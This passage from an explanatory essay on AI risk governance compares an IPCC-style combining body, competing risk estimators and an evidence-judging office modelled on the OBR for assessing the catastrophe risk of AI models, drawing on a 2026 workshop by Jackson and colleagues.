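| A body that combines published models | A range, perhaps 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50 | It is slow, and governments can press for lower figures |
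| Several competing estimators | 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 | People quote the figure they prefer |
| An office that judges evidence | "Weak evidence that safeguards stop 98% of attempts" | It gives no estimate when a decision is due |

The best-known body that combines other people's models is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Participants in the 2026 workshop held by Jackson and colleagues liked the idea of an equivalent for AI. An international body could cover developers in several countries and risks that no single company creates. But the participants thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. They also thought its assessments had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models' projections.

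That criticism is partly right. The IPCC's early projections of average temperature were roughly accurate, but Arctic sea ice has shrunk faster than most models projected. The pressure toward low estimates would probably be worse for AI, because developers and their governments have a direct commercial interest in them. Jackson and colleagues argue that broad participation makes a body more legitimate, while a small group of specialists can act faster but may struggle to win trust. The IPCC also takes several years over each full assessment, so a similar body couldn't score individual models before release. It could provide figures that change slowly, such as how many people attempt a given kind of attack.

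Having several estimators protects against one office's mistakes, and their disagreements show which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes because there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. The combined estimate would therefore depend on the method chosen. For example, the three figures in the table have a median of 1 in 500 but an average of about 1 in 135. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators to developers at random, which would stop companies from choosing the most generous one. They also report the view that nobody should both advise a developer and audit it, which would be hard to arrange while so few people can do the work.

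An office that judged evidence would avoid most of the problems with numbers. Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should check, challenge or extend them. METR already works roughly this way, and so does the OBR when it decides whether a costing is "reasonable and central". Such an office could say something useful about loss of control, where a probability would be little more than a guess.

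The OBR has a government figure to judge, so this design would also depend on making developers state a number. Even then, readers could not tell from the office's verdict alone how safe a model is. A company could get a high rating for showing convincingly that its model carries a 1 in 50 risk of catastrophe, while a company with a much safer model but poor records could get a low one.
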